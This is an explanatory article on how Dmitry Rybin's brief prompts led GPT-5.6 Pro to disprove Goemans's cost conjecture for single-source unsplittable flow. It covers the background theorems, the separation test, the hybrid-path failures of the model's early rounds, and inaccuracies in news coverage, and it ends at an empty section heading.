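# How Dmitry Rybin prompted GPT-5.6 Pro to find the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans counterexample

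## The routing problem and what was known before July 2026

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture concerns the cost of routing goods or data through a network when each shipment has to travel in one piece. Michel Goemans, a mathematician at MIT, proposed it around January 2000, and for twenty-six years nobody could prove or disprove it. On 22 July 2026, the researcher Dmitry Rybin posted on X a seven-vertex network that disproves it, along with the ChatGPT conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro had found the network.

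Jon Kleinberg introduced the underlying problem, single-source unsplittable flow, in 1996. It has practical roots. Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode (2024) point out in *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs* that splitting a data stream over several optical paths takes specialized equipment, and that splitting a freight load over several routes is often impractical.

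### Flows, loads and costs

A network here is a set of vertices joined by one-way links, called arcs. One vertex is the source, and the destinations are called terminals. Each terminal has a demand, the amount that must reach it from the source. *Unsplittable Flows*, a student project at MIT by Cho and Wein, compares the demands to fruit shipped from one depot, with a set number of apples going to one terminal, bananas to another and oranges to a third.

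In a routing plan, the load on an arc is the total amount that travels along it. Each arc also has a unit cost, the price of moving one unit across it, which cannot be negative. The cost of the plan is load times unit cost, summed over all arcs.

In a fractional flow, a demand may be split among several paths. In an unsplittable flow, or unsplittable routing, each demand follows a single path. Good algorithms for computing fractional flows have existed for decades, but unsplittable flows are hard to compute. Even with only two parallel arcs, deciding whether all demands fit within given capacities is as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups of equal sum, an NP-hard problem with no known fast general algorithm. Researchers therefore often start from a fractional flow, convert it into an unsplittable one, and ask how much the conversion increases the loads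 and the cost.

A small example shows most of the problem's features. Two terminals sit at the same vertex, each with a demand of 10, and two parallel arcs lead there from the source. The upper arc is free and the lower arc costs 3 per unit. If the fractional flow sends 4 units of each demand along the upper arc and 6 along the lower, the loads are 8 and 12, and the cost is 12 × 3 = 36.

D is the largest single demand in the network, which is 10 in the example. An unsplittable routing is allowed if its load on every arc is at most the fractional flow's load plus D. In the example, an allowed routing puts at most 18 on the upper arc and 22 on the lower.

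| Unsplittable routing | Upper arc (limit 18) | Lower arc (limit 22) | Cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demands on the upper arc | 20 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One demand on each arc | 10 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Both demands on the lower arc | 0 | 20 | 60 | Yes |

The load limit rules out the cheapest routing, but the next cheapest is allowed and costs 30, which is still less than 36. A counterexample to the conjecture is a network in which every routing that meets the load limits costs more than the fractional flow.

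### The theorem of 1999

It is not obvious that allowed routings always exist. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999), in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem*, proved that they do. If x_a is the load of a fractional flow on arc a, there is always an unsplittable flow whose load y_a satisfies

y_a ≤ x_a + D on every arc a.

(They in fact proved slightly more, that the excess is strictly smaller than D.) No costs appear in the statement.

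Their proof is an algorithm that moves the terminals back to the source. Whenever an arc into a terminal carries at least that terminal's demand, the algorithm can move the terminal back across the arc and subtract the demand from the arc's flow. When no terminal can move, the algorithm finds a closed loop that follows some arcs forwards and others backwards. It takes the same amount of flow off each forward arc as it adds to each backward arc, until an arc is empty or a terminal can move. The algorithm chooses the loop so that flow rises only on arcs beyond which the remaining network no longer branches. The demands that crossed such an arc before the branching ended fit within its original load, and at most one more terminal crosses it afterwards, so the final load exceeds the original by less than one demand.

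The bound D is essentially the best possible. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans give a network with arcs of capacity 1, four terminals with demand 0.75 and one with demand 1. A fractional flow can meet these demands within the capacities, but every unsplittable flow overloads some arc by 0.75. In larger versions of the network, the overload gets arbitrarily close to D.

The 1999 algorithm does not take cost into account, so it can raise the cost by an arbitrarily large factor. Skutella (2001), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, gives a network with six terminals in which the fractional flow costs 2ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small, but the algorithm always returns a routing that costs at least 1.

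### Goemans's cost conjecture

Goemans conjectured that a better choice of routing would avoid the extra cost. With c_a for the unit cost of arc a, the cost conjecture is that every fractional flow x has an unsplittable flow y that meets two conditions at once:

- y_a ≤ x_a + D on every arc a, as in the theorem;
- the total of c_a · y_a over all arcs is at most the total of c_a · x_a.

In words, some allowed routing always costs no more than the fractional flow.

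The 1999 article does not contain the conjecture. Skutella credits it to a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000 in the closing remarks of his article. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the same date in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, taking it from a later article by Salazar and Skutella.

The name used in the news is therefore a little misleading, because Dinitz, Garg and Goemans share the theorem but the conjecture is Goemans's alone. Rybin already used the name "Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture" in his first prompt, which Ge and colleagues reprint, and it has remained in use. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) carefully distinguish the two statements in the abstract of *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, but even they put all three names on the file that holds their computer-checked proof. The short name could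 easily lead readers to think that the 1999 theorem is false, when only the cost conjecture has been disproved. Allowed routings exist in Rybin's network, as the theorem requires, but all of them are too expensive.

Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues use an equivalent form of the conjecture that does not mention costs: every fractional flow is a weighted average of allowed routings. In the small example, the fractional flow had loads of 8 and 12. Giving weight 0.8 to the routing with one demand on each arc, and weight 0.2 to the routing with both demands on the lower arc, produces these loads, since 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The weighted average of the two routings' costs therefore equals the cost of the fractional flow, whatever the unit costs are, so at least one of the routings costs no more than the fractional flow.

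A search for counterexamples uses the converse. If a fractional flow lies outside the set of all weighted averages of allowed routings, then some flat surface separates the two, and its coefficients serve as unit costs under which the fractional flow is cheaper than every allowed routing. Some coefficients may be negative, which the conjecture does not permit. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows the standard fix for a network without directed loops, which is to shift the costs so that all paths to the same terminal change by the same amount. This leaves every comparison intact. Checking whether the fractional flow lies outside the set, known as a separation test, either produces suitable costs or shows that none exist for that flow.

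### What spoke for the conjecture

The conjecture is trivially true for a single terminal, since no path can carry more than D. The other evidence for it came from special cases.

Skutella proved the conjecture for demands where, of any two, one is a multiple of the other. His algorithm starts with the smallest demand and rounds the flow so that every arc's load becomes a multiple of it. A classical result about network flows guarantees that this can be done without raising the cost or lifting any load past the next multiple. The algorithm then assigns paths to the terminals with that demand and repeats the process for the next size. With demands of 1, 2 and 4, the first rounding adds less than 1 to any arc, the second at most 1 and the third at most 2, so the total increase stays below 4, which is D.

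Without divisibility, the argument fails at the first step. Rybin's network, for example, has demands of 15, 10 and 15, and no flow in multiples of 10 can deliver 15. For arbitrary demands, Skutella could still keep the cost down, but only by letting the load on an arc grow from x_a to almost 2x_a + D.

A second case came from scheduling, where every path runs from the source through one of several machines to a job. Routing a job's demand whole then means running the job on one machine. A method by Shmoys and Tardos, which Cho and Wein explain, proves the conjecture for these networks. For each machine, the method takes the pieces of jobs that the fractional plan puts there, sorts them by the length of the whole job, longest first, and packs them in that order into bins, each of which holds fractions adding up to one job. The final schedule takes at most one job from each bin. A job from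 the second bin is no longer than any job with a piece in the first, so it takes no more time than the plan gave to the first bin. The same is true of each later bin and the one before it. The schedule therefore exceeds the machine's planned time by at most the length of the job from the first bin, which is at most D. Cho and Wein tried to extend the method to networks with one more layer and reported that they had failed.

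In *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows* (2007), Martens, Salazar and Skutella showed that any fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable flows with the desired load bound, provided that the individual flows may deliver rounded demands instead of the true ones. Their preliminary computations also supported the full conjecture, which never had much other experimental evidence.

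A series-parallel network, such as the pair of parallel arcs above, is built from single arcs by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved the conjecture for all such networks with arbitrary demands. They also proved a stronger result, in which each arc's load is at most D above or below its fractional load and each demand may have its own source. They regard theirs as the first proof of the conjecture for any non-trivial class of networks.

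Planar networks, which can be drawn on paper without crossing arcs, form a much larger class. In *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* (2023), Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen studied planar networks that are also acyclic (without directed cycles). They split the fractional flow into paths that do not cross, numbered the paths in the order they leave the source, and used this structure to pick one path per terminal. They proved that some unsplittable flow stays within D of the fractional load, above and below, if costs are ignored, and that some unsplittable flow stays within 2D without raising the cost.

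The second theorem is close to the cost conjecture, but it allows slack 2D where the conjecture allows only D. Afrasyab checked that Rybin's network is planar, so the conjecture is false even for planar acyclic networks, while the theorem remains true for them. By coincidence, the bibliography of Ramos and colleagues dates the online journal version of the planar result to 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's post.

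Some specialists seemed to expect the conjecture to hold. Traub and colleagues called their result "a further positive sign", and Morell and Skutella had even proposed a stronger version that bounded the loads from below as well as above. But the positive results were limited. Nine months before the counterexample, Swamy, Traub and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* that even a much weaker claim was "wide open". This claim says that the cost need not rise if the extra load may be as large as some fixed multiple of D. They wrote that proving it would be a breakthrough.

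Morell and Skutella had also conjectured that, if costs are ignored, some unsplittable flow always stays within D of the fractional load, above or below. Swamy and colleagues proved that this would imply the cost-preserving version with slack 2D. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (Bérczi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since disproved that conjecture too, with a different counterexample. Rybin's network does not settle whether slack 2D is always enough.

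### Why one example is enough

The cost conjecture covers every network, set of demands, fractional flow and choice of costs. A proof must therefore hold for infinitely many instances, and each of the partial results above left infinitely many open. A single instance is enough to disprove the conjecture, and anybody can check one by going through its unsplittable routings, ruling out those that overload an arc, and comparing the cost of the rest with the cost of the fractional flow. Three terminals with two paths each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routings, which can be checked by hand in a few minutes. For a larger network that Afrasyab built afterwards, with ten terminals and three paths each, a program checked all 59,049.

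Finding the instance is much harder than checking it. The searcher has to choose a topology (the pattern of vertices and arcs), demands, a fractional flow and costs that all work together. A single allowed routing with a low enough cost spoils the instance. That routing may use a path the designer never intended, because where two planned paths meet, a shipment can follow the start of one and the end of the other. The earlier theorems narrow the search by showing that a counterexample must contain two demands where neither is a multiple of the other, and that its network cannot be series-parallel or of the two-layer scheduling kind.

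A problem like this suits a system that can propose candidates and test them with a program, since a wrong candidate wastes only the time it takes. GPT-5.6 Pro, which people used through ChatGPT, was such a system in July 2026. OpenAI uses the name Pro for versions of its models that use more computation on a question before they answer. In Rybin's conversation, the model reasoned for more than five hours over four prompts. It could also run calculations as it reasoned, and Ge and colleagues, who studied the public record of the conversation, found that the model eliminated thousands of candidates by computation.

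## The four prompts and how long the model ran

Rybin announced the result on X on 22 July 2026, in a few lines above a picture of the network. "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is false," he wrote. Zucker reprinted the post the next day in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*. Rybin gave the cost of the fractional flow as 58, and wrote that any unsplittable flow with a "capacity violation" of at most 15 costs at least 60. By capacity he meant the fractional flow's load on an arc, and D is 15 in this network, so these flows are exactly the allowed routings. He also wrote that the problem had been open for about 30 years, which is right for Kleinberg's routing problem of 1996 but a little long for the cost conjecture, which dates from 2000.

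The post ended with a link to the ChatGPT conversation, so readers could go through Rybin's prompts and the model's answers in order. But the transcript does not record everything that happened between a prompt and its answer, and Ge and colleagues could not find in it the step that led the model to the final network.

Rybin also announced the result on LinkedIn. Ge and colleagues report that people who responded there asked whether a deterministic procedure could have searched more efficiently, why nobody had found such a small example before, what was special about its topology, and what ideas ChatGPT had used to construct it. Rybin's prompts don't help answer these questions, because they contain almost no mathematics.

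### The wording of the prompts

Ge and colleagues reprint all four prompts word for word. The first has 22 words and is the only one that names the problem: "Construct a counterexample to general (non-planar) case of Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture." Rybin then told the model, "You should do a breakthrough", and asked it to find a structured counterexample.

Rybin named the conjecture but did not state it, so the model had to supply the definitions and load limits and infer that he meant the cost conjecture, not the 1999 theorem. It interpreted the name as he intended. According to Ge and colleagues, it was already running separation tests on its candidates in the first round.

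Rybin asked for a disproof. If he had asked whether the conjecture was true, the model might have spent part of its time looking for a proof. The partial results published before July 2026 all supported the conjecture, so a disproof was the less expected outcome.

The words "general (non-planar) case" are harder to interpret. They most naturally mean the conjecture for all networks, planar or not. Rybin may have added them because Traub and colleagues had already come close to the conjecture for planar acyclic networks. Read literally, "non-planar" would have excluded the network that the model eventually returned, which is planar. Under the broader reading, that network is a valid answer because a planar counterexample also disproves the general conjecture.

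"Structured" has no technical meaning here. Presumably Rybin wanted a network built on a principle a person could follow, rather than arbitrary numbers from a random search. The call for a breakthrough has no mathematical content. One conversation is not enough to tell whether either phrase affected the result.

The second prompt reads in full, "Please continue research and find a complete unconditional counterexample." A complete counterexample includes everything needed to check it: the network, the demands, the fractional flow and the costs. An unconditional one does not rest on an unproved assumption, so a network that works only if every shipment keeps to its intended path would not qualify. Rybin's request for both qualities suggests that the first answer had fallen short of them.

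In his 15-word third prompt, Rybin asked the model to continue and to have "a clear strategy obtained from deeper understanding of the problem structure". This is the only prompt about method, but Rybin suggested no technique and pointed to no particular feature of the problem.

The fourth prompt has 12 words. "It's enough of partial results," Rybin wrote, "let's finish with a complete unconditional counterexample." He set the same standard as in the second prompt, but now also told the model that he did not want another report of partial progress.

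None of the four prompts contains a formula, a construction or a reference to an article. In them, Rybin didn't tell the model what was wrong with an earlier answer. He also gave no instructions about checking the answer or writing programs. After the first prompt, the only mathematical term he used was "counterexample". The last three prompts, 36 words in all, could follow almost any request to disprove a conjecture, and they depend on the earlier conversation for the problem and the model's previous attempts.

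Ge and colleagues later gave GPT-5.6 Pro a 64-word prompt, longer than Rybin's four combined, to find more counterexamples on the same network. They attached a note with their own theory, listed the data they wanted for each example, and asked for "a complete exact verification" of the load limits and the cost gap. Their request was easier to specify because they already knew what a counterexample looked like.

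Rybin's prompts total 58 words, the same count PCWPlus.hu reports in its Hungarian news article *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést*. In the reprint by Ge and colleagues, the first prompt contains "astructured" without a space, and the total is 57 if that counts as one word. Rybin may have made the typo himself, or Ge and colleagues may have introduced it when they copied the text.

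### Whether Rybin attached a file

One report of the conversation mentions a file attached to the first prompt, but neither the file's existence nor its contents have been established. Ge and colleagues reprint only the text, and Zucker introduces the four messages as "all that he told the model".

If Rybin attached a file, the 58 words were not his whole input. In *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, Nikitas (2026) reports for HuffPost Greece that Rybin told the press he had spent many weeks on the problem before he turned to ChatGPT. Notes from those weeks could have given the model ideas, or at least a list of approaches that fail. A published article would have mattered less, though it would have supplied the definitions that the prompt leaves out. Without knowing whether there was a file, we can say only that the text Rybin typed gave the model no mathematics.

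### Reasoning time and elapsed time

Ge and colleagues give an approximate reasoning time for each round, meaning the time the model spent on a prompt before it answered.

| Round | Words in the prompt | Reasoning time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 53 min | 53 min |
| 2 | 9 | 89 min | 2 h 22 min |
| 3 | 15 | 94 min | 3 h 56 min |
| 4 | 12 | 88 min | 5 h 24 min |

The model ran for 324 minutes in total. About five sixths of that came after its first answer, so a user who stopped there would have seen less than an hour of the search.

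Nikitas and PCWPlus.hu both round the same total to the nearest half hour, giving about five and a half hours, which is consistent with the "more than five hours" reported by Ge and colleagues. The longest single run lasted 94 minutes. The model stopped three times with an answer that contained no counterexample, and each time it resumed only because Rybin sent another prompt. Nikitas's description can therefore mislead, because it says the model worked autonomously for about five and a half hours until it reached the result, which sounds like one unbroken run.

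The elapsed time, from the first prompt to the last answer, has not been established either. It must be at least as long as the reasoning time, because each prompt came after the previous answer. How much longer depends on how quickly Rybin replied, which could have been within minutes or the next morning. The five and a half hours reported in the news is unlikely to be the elapsed time as well, because that would leave him about six minutes in total to read three answers and write three prompts.

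Reasoning time is also a poor measure of how much computation the model used. A minute of GPT-5.6 Pro does not equal a minute of another model, so comparing runs of the same model is safer. Four of the later searches that Ge and colleagues ran with GPT-5.6 Pro took about 25, 50, 62 and 75 minutes. Rybin's last three rounds each took longer than any of these, but not by much. He sent the model back to the same problem three times, which stands out more than the length of the rounds.

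### Errors in the news reports

News coverage of the conversation contains several mistakes, some of them small. The headlines of Nikitas and of Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026) repeat Rybin's figure of 30 years for the conjecture's age, and PCWPlus.hu gives it as nearly 30. Life.ru also traces the news to a register of diplomas at HSE University in Moscow, where Rybin studied, although he had announced the result himself on X. An automatically generated summary above the article by Nikitas attributes the discovery to brief autonomous processing, but its next point gives the time as five and a half hours.

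Rybin's four prompts contain seven sentences, not three, as has also been claimed. The second prompt has one sentence and the others have two each. A garbled version of the fourth prompt has also circulated. Ge and colleagues took the wording quoted above from the public record.

The reports are least reliable on the three follow-up prompts. Life.ru reported that Rybin asked the model several times not to stop searching, and PCWPlus.hu reported that he encouraged it three times not to stop. According to Nikitas, the last three prompts simply urged the model to continue. These are paraphrases, and none of Rybin's prompts contains the word "stop". He used "continue" in the second and third prompts and asked the model to finish in the fourth.

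The paraphrases also omit everything in the follow-ups except the encouragement. In the second and fourth prompts, Rybin described what would count as an answer, and in the third he asked for a strategy. Anyone who repeated the experiment with only an instruction to keep going would be testing something different. If the model failed, they could not tell whether it lacked persistence or a clear standard to meet.

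Translation has altered the first prompt too. In Nikitas's Greek version, Rybin asks the model to make a "discovery", which is weaker than "breakthrough" and would not lead a reader back to the English words. Life.ru keeps the stronger word but says that Rybin kept insisting and urged the model to make a breakthrough after it failed to produce a full solution. Rybin had used the phrase in the first prompt, before the model had tried anything, and the next three answers contained no counterexample. A reader of Life.ru could easily conclude, wrongly, that the phrase turned the search around.

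## Three rounds without a counterexample

In the first round, according to Ge and colleagues, the model designed small network modules, each intended to force a conflict among a few chosen paths, and tried to join them into a complete counterexample. Computer scientists call such modules gadgets and often use them to prove that a problem is hard. They are appealing because a module with two or three paths is small enough to check by hand.

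Two terminals can conflict over a single shared arc. Suppose that each has a demand of 10 and a free path (one of zero cost) across the arc, and that the fractional flow sends 4 units of each demand that way. The arc then carries 8 units and D is 10, so an allowed routing may put at most 18 on it. One terminal can take its free path, but both together would put 20 units on the arc. They form a blocked pair, meaning that they cannot both take their free paths in an allowed routing. If the only alternatives are paid paths, which have a positive cost, at least one terminal must send its whole demand along a paid path.

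One blocked pair does not disprove the cost conjecture. The fractional flow in this example sends the other 6 units of each demand along paths that have a cost, 12 units in all, while an allowed routing with one terminal on its free path sends only 10 units along such paths. If there are three such terminals and every two of them form a blocked pair, an allowed routing has to send two whole demands, or 20 units, along paths that have a cost, while the fractional flow sends only 18. So a designer needs several conflicts at once, and modules look like a natural way to get them.

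### The separation test

To evaluate each candidate, the model used the separation test, in an exact form that Ge and colleagues describe. It has four steps:

1. Fix the network, the demands and a fractional flow, and compute the load x_a on every arc a.
2. List every path from the source to each terminal, including paths that the designer did not have in mind.
3. Go through all combinations of one path per terminal, add up the loads, and keep the combinations that put at most x_a + D on every arc. These are the allowed routings.
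4. Look for weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make the average load of the allowed routings exactly x_a on every arc.

The fourth step is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly at this size.

If the weights exist, no choice of costs makes the candidate a counterexample. If they do not, the software can also return separating costs, though some may be negative.

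The model did not have to guess costs because the separation test covers all possible costs at once. If a searcher picks costs first and then finds an allowed routing with a low enough cost, that rules out only those costs, and infinitely many others remain.

In the example with three blocked pairs, the software might return a cost of −3 for each unit that arrives by a free path and 0 for everything else. The fractional flow sends 12 units by free paths, so its total cost is −36. No allowed routing sends more than 10 units that way, so none has a total below −30. These costs separate the fractional flow from every allowed routing, but some of them are negative.

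Afrasyab uses a cost shift to fix this. It assigns a number π to every vertex and replaces the cost p of an arc from u to v with p + π(u) − π(v). Along a path, the numbers at the intermediate vertices cancel, so the path's cost changes only by the source's number minus the terminal's. In the example, π is −3 at the three terminals and 0 everywhere else. The last arc of each free path then costs −3 + 0 + 3 = 0, and the last arc of each paid path costs 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. Every routing plan delivers all 30 units at 3 more per unit, so every total rises by 90. The fractional flow now costs 54, the cheapest allowed routing costs 60, and no arc has a negative cost.

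Suitable numbers always exist in a network without directed loops. For example, π(v) can be the lowest total cost of any path from the source to v under the original signed costs. The adjusted cost of an arc from u to v then cannot be negative, because going to u and across that arc is one way to reach v. If a directed loop had a negative total cost, there might be no lowest cost, because each extra lap would reduce the total further. That may be why the model's random networks were all acyclic.

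The searcher still has to choose the topology, the demands and the fractional flow, and a poor choice of flow can make the search miss a good network. Suppose that in the three-terminal example the flow sends f units of each demand free instead of 4. A shared arc then has a load of 2f and a limit of 2f + 10. The limits block pairs only if they are below 20, so f must be less than 5. The total sent free, 3f, must also exceed the 10 units that an allowed routing can send free, so f must be greater than 3⅓. A program that tried only f = 3 and f = 5 would find nothing, although f = 4 separates the flow from the intended routings.

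### Thousands of negative tests

The model reported testing 7,248 small layered instances and 378 larger acyclic networks that it generated at random. In a layered network, the vertices usually sit in successive rows and the arcs run from one row to the next. None of the instances was a valid counterexample.

These counts come from the model, and Ge and colleagues repeat them. They add up to 7,626 instances, or about 144 a minute over the 53-minute first round, so the model clearly ran most of these tests with a program. The larger networks were probably much slower to test. Five terminals with ten paths each have 100,000 routings, and a program has to compute the loads of all of them before it can look for weights.

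It is hard to say how much the negative results rule out. Each one eliminates every choice of costs for one network with one set of demands and one fractional flow. The same network could still give a counterexample with a different flow, and the range between 3⅓ and 5 units in the example above shows how much the choice of flow can matter. Ge and colleagues do not report how the model chose its demands and flows, or how many different topologies the 7,248 instances contained.

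Earlier theorems may also have ruled out some of the instances as counterexamples. A search over small layered networks with small whole-number demands could easily include proven special cases unless the model filtered them out first.

### Hybrid paths

According to Ge and colleagues, the modules failed mainly when the model connected them, because the shared arcs created hybrid paths, unplanned routes that join the start of one intended path to the end of another. Some candidates had seemed to separate the fractional flow from the allowed routings, but the separation disappeared once the model included the hybrid paths.

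The following network is an illustration and not one of the model's candidates. It turns the three blocked pairs from above into an actual network. There are three terminals, each with a demand of 10, and three shared arcs called A, B and C. Each terminal has a paid path straight from the source, which costs 3 per unit or 30 for the whole demand. Each also has a free path across two of the shared arcs, with free connecting arcs in between:

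| Terminal | Intended free path | Units sent free | Units sent on the paid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | source → A → B → terminal 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | source → A → C → terminal 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | source → B → C → terminal 3 | 4 | 6 |

Each shared arc lies on two free paths, so it carries 8 units in the fractional flow, and a routing may put up to 18 on it. The free paths of terminals 1 and 2 share arc A, those of 1 and 3 share B, and those of 2 and 3 share C. If any two terminals both used their free paths, they would put 20 units on their shared arc, so every two terminals form a blocked pair. The fractional flow sends 18 units along paths that aren't free and costs 54. With two intended paths per terminal, there are eight routings. Four overload an arc, three cost 60, and the one that uses no free paths costs 90. Counting only these eight routings, the network is a counterexample with a gap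 of 6.

The list is incomplete. Terminal 3's free path needs a connecting arc from the source to the start of B, and terminal 1's flow can also take that arc, cross B and reach its destination without using A. Terminal 2's flow is then the only flow on A, and it continues across C. Each of the three shared arcs carries 10 units, well below the limit of 18. The connecting arc to B carried 4 units in the fractional flow, so it may carry 14, and terminal 1's flow uses only 10. Terminals 1 and 2 now have free paths, only terminal 3's path adds to the cost, and the total falls to 30.

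The network has other hybrid paths. The route to terminal 2 can cross B and C, or all three shared arcs, and the route to terminal 3 can cross A and C, or all three. Including the paid paths, terminal 1 has three routes and terminals 2 and 3 have four each, which makes 48 routings instead of 8.

A designer might try to save the construction by charging for the connecting arc that terminal 1 borrowed. But terminal 3's free path uses that arc as well, so the fractional flow would become more expensive too. The separation test shows that no such repair can work. These five allowed routings, each with a weight of one fifth, average out to the fractional flow:

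| Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | Terminal 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, C | paid | 30 |
| A, B | paid | paid | 60 |
| paid | A, C | paid | 60 |
| paid | paid | B, C | 60 |
| paid | paid | A, B, C | 60 |

Arc A, for example, carries 10 units in four of the five routings, for an average of 8. The connecting arc from the source to B carries 10 units in the first and fourth routings, for an average of 4. The averages match the fractional flow on all the other arcs too, and the average cost is 270 / 5 = 54. Whatever costs the designer assigns to the arcs, the average cost of the five routings will therefore equal the cost of the fractional flow, so at least one routing will cost no more than that.

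The conflict between terminals 2 and 3 still holds because C is the last shared arc on every free path to either of them. The other two conflicts fail because at least one terminal in each pair can be reached without crossing the arc where the two paths were supposed to meet.

Afrasyab later used this observation to build networks whose conflicts remain even when hybrid paths are allowed. Each conflict depends on an extra terminal, and every path to that terminal must cross one of a few contested arcs immediately before its final step. A hybrid path can add other arcs before the contested arc, but it cannot avoid crossing that arc.

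Even so, hybrid paths limited what Afrasyab could achieve in the ten-terminal network mentioned earlier. Five of its terminals can each take either a free path or one with a cost, and the other five create conflicts. If the load on an arc may exceed the fractional load by at most 7/12 of D, the cheapest routing costs 151/17, or about 8.88, and the fractional flow costs 1/102 less. Once the permitted excess reaches 79/120 of D, or about two thirds, the five extra terminals can travel along the starts of other terminals' free paths, which allows a routing that costs only 5. The conjecture permits an excess of D, so this network is not a counterexample, and Afrasyab does not present it as one. Afrasyab built it within five days of Rybin's post and had a working example to study, which the model lacked during its first three rounds.

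Hybrid paths are a weakness of the modular method. They appear only when modules share arcs, so a designer can check a module completely and still know little about the assembled network. Keeping the modules apart would prevent hybrid paths, but it would also prevent the conflicts from interacting, which a counterexample requires.

### Why equal demands can never work

In the second and third rounds, the model still found no counterexample, but it began to produce some theoretical results. Ge and colleagues discuss these two rounds together, so it is not clear which round produced which result. The most useful result is that a counterexample cannot have equal demands at all its terminals, whatever the topology.

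They report the result without the model's argument, but the standard proof is short. Let every demand be d, so D = d. Divide all demands and loads by d. Each terminal now needs 1 unit, and arc a carries x_a / d, which is usually not a whole number. Round each load up to a whole number and use the result as the arc's capacity. The scaled flow fits within these capacities.

The proof now uses the classical fact that a flow with whole-number demands and capacities is a weighted average of whole-number flows that respect the same capacities. The difference between what enters a vertex and what leaves it is always whole, so no vertex can touch exactly one arc with a fractional load. Following the fractional arcs from vertex to vertex, ignoring their direction, therefore eventually closes a loop. Pushing flow around the loop adds to the arcs that point forwards and subtracts the same amount from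 those that point backwards. Doing this until a load becomes whole gives one new flow, and starting again from the original flow and likewise pushing the other way gives another. The original flow lies between these two, so it is a weighted average of them, and each has fewer fractional loads than the original. Repeating the step eventually leaves only whole-number flows. No load ever passes a whole number on the way, so the capacities still hold.

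A whole-number flow that delivers 1 unit to each terminal sends each unit along a single path. Any loop that delivers nothing can be removed without raising the cost. Multiplying each of these flows by d gives an unsplittable routing of the original demands. Each routing's load on arc a is at most d times the rounded-up value of x_a / d, which is less than x_a + d. Since d equals D, all these routings are allowed. Their weighted average is the original fractional flow, so at least one routing costs no more than that flow.

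The network with arcs A, B and C has three demands of 10, so this result rules it out as a counterexample without any need to check hybrid paths. In the proof, dividing by 10 turns a load of 8 into 0.8, which rounds up to 1, so the averaging only needs routings that put at most 10 units on any shared arc. All five routings in the table stay within that limit on A, B and C.

The proof works for equal demands because dividing by the common demand leaves each terminal needing a single unit, which cannot split. With unequal demands of 10 and 8, one could still divide by 2 and average over whole-number flows, but the terminals would then need 5 and 4 units, and a whole-number flow can send those units along different paths.

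The result for equal demands was not new, since they are the simplest case of Skutella's theorem on demands that divide one another. Bérczi and colleagues note that Morell and Skutella's related conjecture without costs also holds for such demands. The model may have recalled Skutella's theorem, or it may have reached the special case through its own failed attempts, as Ge and colleagues' account suggests.

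The result was useful to the search whether or not it was new. Giving every terminal a demand of 1 is the obvious way to start designing a module, because the loads are then easy to count. After the second or third round, the model had a reason to abandon all such designs without testing each one. It still had no indication of how unequal the demands should be.

### The two-terminal anchor and other partial results

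The model also tried what Ge and colleagues call a "two-terminal anchor construction" and afterwards explained why it had failed. They do not describe the construction or give the model's explanation. Presumably one terminal was meant to keep the other on its expensive route.

A second made-up network shows how two terminals can look sufficient. Terminal 1 has a demand of 10, terminal 2 has a demand of 8, and they share two arcs, E and F. Terminal 2 has two free paths, one across E and one across F, and the fractional flow sends 4 units along each. Terminal 1 has a free path across E and then F, which carries 1 unit, and a path that costs 1 per unit, which carries the other 9. The fractional flow therefore costs 9. Each shared arc carries 5 units and may carry up to 15.

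On the intended paths, terminal 1 can never be routed at zero cost. Terminal 2 has to send its 8 units through either E or F, and the zero-cost route for terminal 1 would add 10 to both, making 18 on one of them. Routing terminal 1 therefore costs 10, which is more than 9. Neither demand is a multiple of the other, so the results on equal and divisible demands do not apply.

Again the flaw is a hybrid path. Terminal 2 needs a connecting arc from the source to F, and terminal 1 can take it. If terminal 1 travels across F alone and terminal 2 across E, no arc exceeds its limit and nobody pays. Changing the costs does not help here either, because the fractional flow is once more a weighted average of allowed routings:

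| Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | E | 0.1 | 0 |
| paid | E | 0.4 | 10 |
| paid | F | 0.375 | 10 |
| paid | E, F | 0.125 | 10 |

The last line contains a second hybrid path, in which terminal 2 crosses both shared arcs. The average cost is 9, as required.

It is unknown whether the model's anchor failed in the same way. Ge and colleagues later proved that, on the tree inside Rybin's network, adding a second path for only one or two terminals cannot produce a counterexample, but the model did not have that proof.

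The model also reportedly narrowed part of its search to 24 states. Ge and colleagues leave this figure out of their account of the search, and it means little without a definition of "state". A state could be a combination of paths, a pattern of overloaded arcs or a stage in some larger case analysis. Reducing a complete list of possibilities to 24 would have been substantial progress, but if the states all belonged to a single family of constructions, we could conclude nothing from them about networks outside it.

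Together, the partial results were evidence against the first round's plan. Ge and colleagues took them to suggest that a counterexample would need several unequal, interacting demands and an obstruction that belongs to the whole network rather than to any one module. The model had not proved this, but it was a reasonable guess after a run of failures. It left open how many terminals to use, how to connect them and what the demands should be.

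### What the model said about its failures

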